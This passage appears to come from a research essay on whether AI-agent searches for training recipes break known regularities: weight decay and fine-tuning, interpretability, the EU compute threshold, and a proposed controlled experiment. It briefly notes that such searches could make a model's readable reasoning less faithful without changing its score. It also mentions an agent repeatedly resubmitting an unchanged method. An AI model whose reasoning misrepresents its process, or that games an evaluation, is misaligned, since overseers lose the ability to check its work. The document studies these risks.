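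In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), image classifiers trained with methods based on Muon reached the lowest training loss, but those trained with methods based on AdamW ended up more accurate. Overfitting might explain that result, and a search scored on held-out text is better protected against overfitting. On language models, the Muon-based methods also had the best validation scores.

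The clearest measured conflict is between validation loss and performance after fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained five groups of models with different values of weight decay, a setting (usually 0.1 by default) that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. They then fine-tuned the models and compared the value that gave the lowest validation loss with the value that gave the best average score on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

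| Models | Tokens per parameter | Best decay for loss | Best decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, a search scored on validation loss would have picked a weight decay value too low for the finished model. Weight decay is a standard setting, and Karpathy's agent changed its schedule during its two-day run. But Han and colleagues tested only a few values, and the effect was absent in the largest model, so it may matter less at full size.

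Zhang and colleagues' comparison of optimizers suggested that interpretability findings about one network may not carry over to the next. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that the optimizer affects both the structure of the weight matrices and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes for each input. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Martens, 2025) argues that the optimizer determines what kind of solution training finds as well as how fast it gets there. Redoing the findings for each model is a nuisance, but it may still be possible with the same method. It would be worse if the method failed too. One such method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features, which people can often label. On a new kind of model, the features might explain little of the behaviour or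 match nothing that people can name.

Jesse Hoogland says in his 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations, while the same architecture trained on different data produces completely different models. If he is right, searches that change only the architecture and optimizer are unlikely to make interpretability methods fail, but searches that change the data are more likely to.

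Readable reasoning is harder to assess. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people read these steps to check what a model is doing. Chen and colleagues could quote an agent's explanation of why it kept resubmitting an unchanged method. Models mostly learn to reason at length during later training, which searches like autoresearch don't reach, so a recipe could make the reasoning terser or less faithful without affecting the score.

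### Europe's compute threshold

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, calls compute the best available proxy for capability before deployment, because companies can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it. According to the study, the link between capability and compute in the first stage of training has weakened, partly because newer models gain ability from synthetic data and extra computation when they answer.

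The 10^25 threshold is still in force. It appears in the official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. The text also requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, for instance because of algorithmic improvements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

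Any successful search for efficiency weakens this regularity, even without strange side effects. If efficiency improves by 2.83× a year, the historical estimate of Ho and colleagues, then after two and a half years a model trained with about 7 × 10^23 operations could match one that once needed 10^25. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. To keep catching models of the same ability, regulators would have to halve the threshold every seven or eight months at the low end and every two months at the high end. An earlier paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), predicted that the link between compute and risk would weaken gradually. That seems right for a series of 1% improvements, but a large gain that one company keeps secret would look sudden to a regulator.

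It isn't even obvious which way the threshold should move. Bertuzzi reports that tens of models were expected to cross it within months, because companies also use more compute every year. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would probably mean raising it. Regulators who worry about a fixed level of dangerous ability would have to lower it. Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise advises against using compute alone, but either approach only helps if somebody evaluates the model itself.

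### The case for deeper understanding

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that practical knowledge of what works won't be enough to make advanced AI safe. Their main example is the steam engine, which engineers improved by tinkering. Accidents followed as the engineers raised pressures and temperatures beyond their experience. In the paper's account, safety eventually required a theory of thermodynamics. Recipe search resembles this tinkering but is faster.

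They also offer a mathematical reason why loss alone says too little, from a field called singular learning theory. Imagine two regions of parameter settings. One contains a simple solution with a slightly higher loss, and the other a complex solution with a lower loss. After n training examples, an idealized Bayesian learner gives more probability to the region with the smaller value of

n × loss + λ × log n

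where λ measures the complexity of the solution. Let δ be the difference in loss and Λ the difference in complexity. The learner favours the simple solution as long as

n / log n < Λ / δ

With a loss difference of 0.001 and a complexity difference of 10, the learner switches to the more accurate solution at about 117,000 examples. Before that point, it selects the simpler solution, which fits the data less well and may not be the one the developers intended. A new recipe might move this point or change which solutions are simple for the network, and the loss curve might not show it.

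Real training isn't Bayesian, so this is more an analogy than a prediction. The best support Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite is that small Transformers trained on a regression task first approached a general solution and later moved to one that memorised the examples. Their argument is also mainly about data. They concede that machine learning reached its present abilities with essentially no theory of this kind, and that the understanding they want may be unattainable.

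The steam engine is also evidence that tests can help before there is a theory. In his talk, Hoogland describes a boiler explosion at Norwich in 1817 that killed ten people. A parliamentary committee then recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests before use. All three measures were empirical, and the theory came decades later. People could make a lot of progress with tests alone because they knew which failure to test for.

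### The refitting reply

The opposing view is that a regularity doesn't need to last forever, because researchers can repeat the measurements and fit a new curve when a recipe changes. They did this when Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute replaced Kaplan's, and *ArchSpace* did the same for two newer designs.

*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) offers good evidence for this view. Its experiments used mixtures of AdamW and Muon in pretraining and again in later training. With one fixed learning rate, models did better in continued pretraining when the two stages used matching optimizers, which made the optimizers seem incompatible. The advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned the learning rate for every combination, so the apparent incompatibility came from keeping a learning rate that no longer suited the new combination.

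But the same study found that using the same optimizer in both stages still reduced forgetting, meaning the model lost less of what it had learned in pretraining. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* also reports this effect. A developer who retuned the learning rate and checked only the final scores would conclude that nothing was wrong. Refitting repairs only the relations that someone measures, and people tend to measure the ones they already suspect have changed. For example, developers used a weight decay of 0.1 in many large training runs without checking how it affected later training.

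Refitting also takes time. Two years passed between Kaplan's rule and Hoffmann's correction, and the EU's threshold still has its 2023 value. An accurate fit can also take substantial compute, because it can require dozens or even hundreds of training runs. A developer couldn't repeat that for each of the 20 changes an agent accepts in two days.

However, the developer only needs new measurements for a recipe that will train an important model, and there may be just a few of those a year. The agents that search for recipes could also run the measurements, as long as the results don't feed back into the score. This weakens the objection about cost, at least for large companies and for properties that are easy to measure.

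Refitting works less well if the spread of deviations grows, as described earlier, because each recipe then needs its own measurements, and what people learn from one recipe helps little with the next.

### What has been measured so far

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have taken recipes found by automated search and checked a range of other regularities against suitable controls. Such a study may exist, but none of the searches described earlier included one. The weight decay results are the closest in subject, but they came from people varying one setting by hand.

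*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the nearest test of searched recipes outside the conditions of their search. The researchers searched for ways to select fine-tuning data for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then tried seven of the resulting recipes on a 7-billion-parameter one. The two best recipes swapped places, and the third fell to fifth. The researchers conclude that strong recipes tend to stay competitive but that their exact order doesn't carry over.

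The recipes' scores differed more on individual benchmarks than in their averages. On the larger model, the first and third recipes averaged 51.92 and 51.76, but the third scored 5.4 points higher on GPQA (difficult science questions) and 4.2 points lower on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Each recipe has only one score per benchmark, so part of these differences could be chance. A search based only on the average would barely distinguish the two models.

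*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that selects post-training recipes by their average score across three domains. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the search reached an average of 41.1 on six benchmarks, compared with 15.4 for the best competing method. The search optimized for those same benchmarks, so the gain doesn't show what happened to other abilities.

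Ning and colleagues warn that this kind of automation could speed up overfitting to benchmarks. They have released their final recipes and trial records, which others could use for a pilot study. But the 45 changes they kept come from only three tasks, and successive recipes share most of their edits. If half of the variation in side effects were common to recipes from the same task, the 45 resulting recipes would provide about as much information as six independent ones.

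### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare recipes that a search accepted with control recipes that are equally far from the same starting recipe but were not selected for their score.

The starting recipe should be well tuned, such as a late record from the NanoGPT speedrun, so that the search doesn't mostly fix existing flaws. A researcher would run 43 separate searches and keep the final recipe from each. For the controls, the same agent would propose edits, but a program would keep them at random and reject only those that crash, until each control had as many edits as the searched recipe it is paired with. Most random edits make a recipe worse, and a bad recipe might behave oddly just because it is bad. To address this, a second set of controls could keep only edits whose effect on the score is too small to distinguish from seed noise.

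The researcher would then retrain every recipe with new random seeds at three sizes, say 30, 124 and 350 million parameters, and measure a fixed panel that the agents had never seen:

- the difference between a model's benchmark accuracy and the accuracy that standard recipes reach at the same loss
- the ratio of the best learning rate at the largest size to the one that the usual transfer rule gives
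- how far the learning rate can rise above its best value before the loss spikes
- the model's score after a fixed course of fine-tuning, with the learning rate tuned each time
- the increase in loss when the weights are rounded to 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run
- how much of the model's performance survives when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations.

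Dividing each deviation by its standard deviation among human-designed recipes would put them on one scale. The panel leaves out the compute threshold because the efficiency gain measures it. It also leaves out readable reasoning because models this small can't reason at length, and testing it would take much larger models and full post-training.

The number of recipes needed depends on how strong a relation the experiment should be able to detect. In the earlier model of residuals and deviations, a correlation of ρ = 0.3 would give the winner of 1,000 trials about a 14% chance of breaking a regularity, three times the ordinary rate. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of ρ, the standard formula is

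n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh ρ)² + 3

For ρ = 0.3, artanh ρ is 0.31 and n is about 85, so 43 searched recipes and 43 controls are just enough. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take 194 recipes, and 0.1 would take 783. Testing six regularities makes a false alarm more likely. Dividing the 5% significance level by six to correct for this raises the number of recipes needed for ρ = 0.3 to about 130.

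A correlation test could miss a growing spread, so the researcher should also compare how widely the deviations scatter in searched recipes and in controls. If the deviations are roughly normal, about 37 recipes in each group would be enough to detect a spread 1.6 times as wide among the searched recipes.

The pretraining would be feasible. With seven runs per recipe at each size and 20 tokens per parameter, 86 recipes would take about 10^22 operations, or very roughly 7,000 hours on an H100. Prime Intellect's search in May used twice as many hours on a faster chip. The searches, fine-tuning and interpretability work would take additional compute. Prime Intellect's August study produced 153 separate runs, which could supply many of the searched recipes, though only for changes to the optimizer and its settings.

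The result would support the worry if searched recipes deviated more than both kinds of control, the deviations grew with the efficiency gain, and they persisted in the larger models. It would support the sceptics if searched recipes stayed as close to the known regularities as the controls did. If all the groups deviated equally, the cause would be distance from the standard recipe, not selection for a good score. Long searches would still be risky, but limiting the number of edits might be enough to control the risk.

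An observed correlation of zero across 85 recipes would not rule out a nonzero true correlation, because the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.21 to 0.21. A true correlation of 0.21 would double the chance that the winner of 1,000 trials breaks a given regularity.
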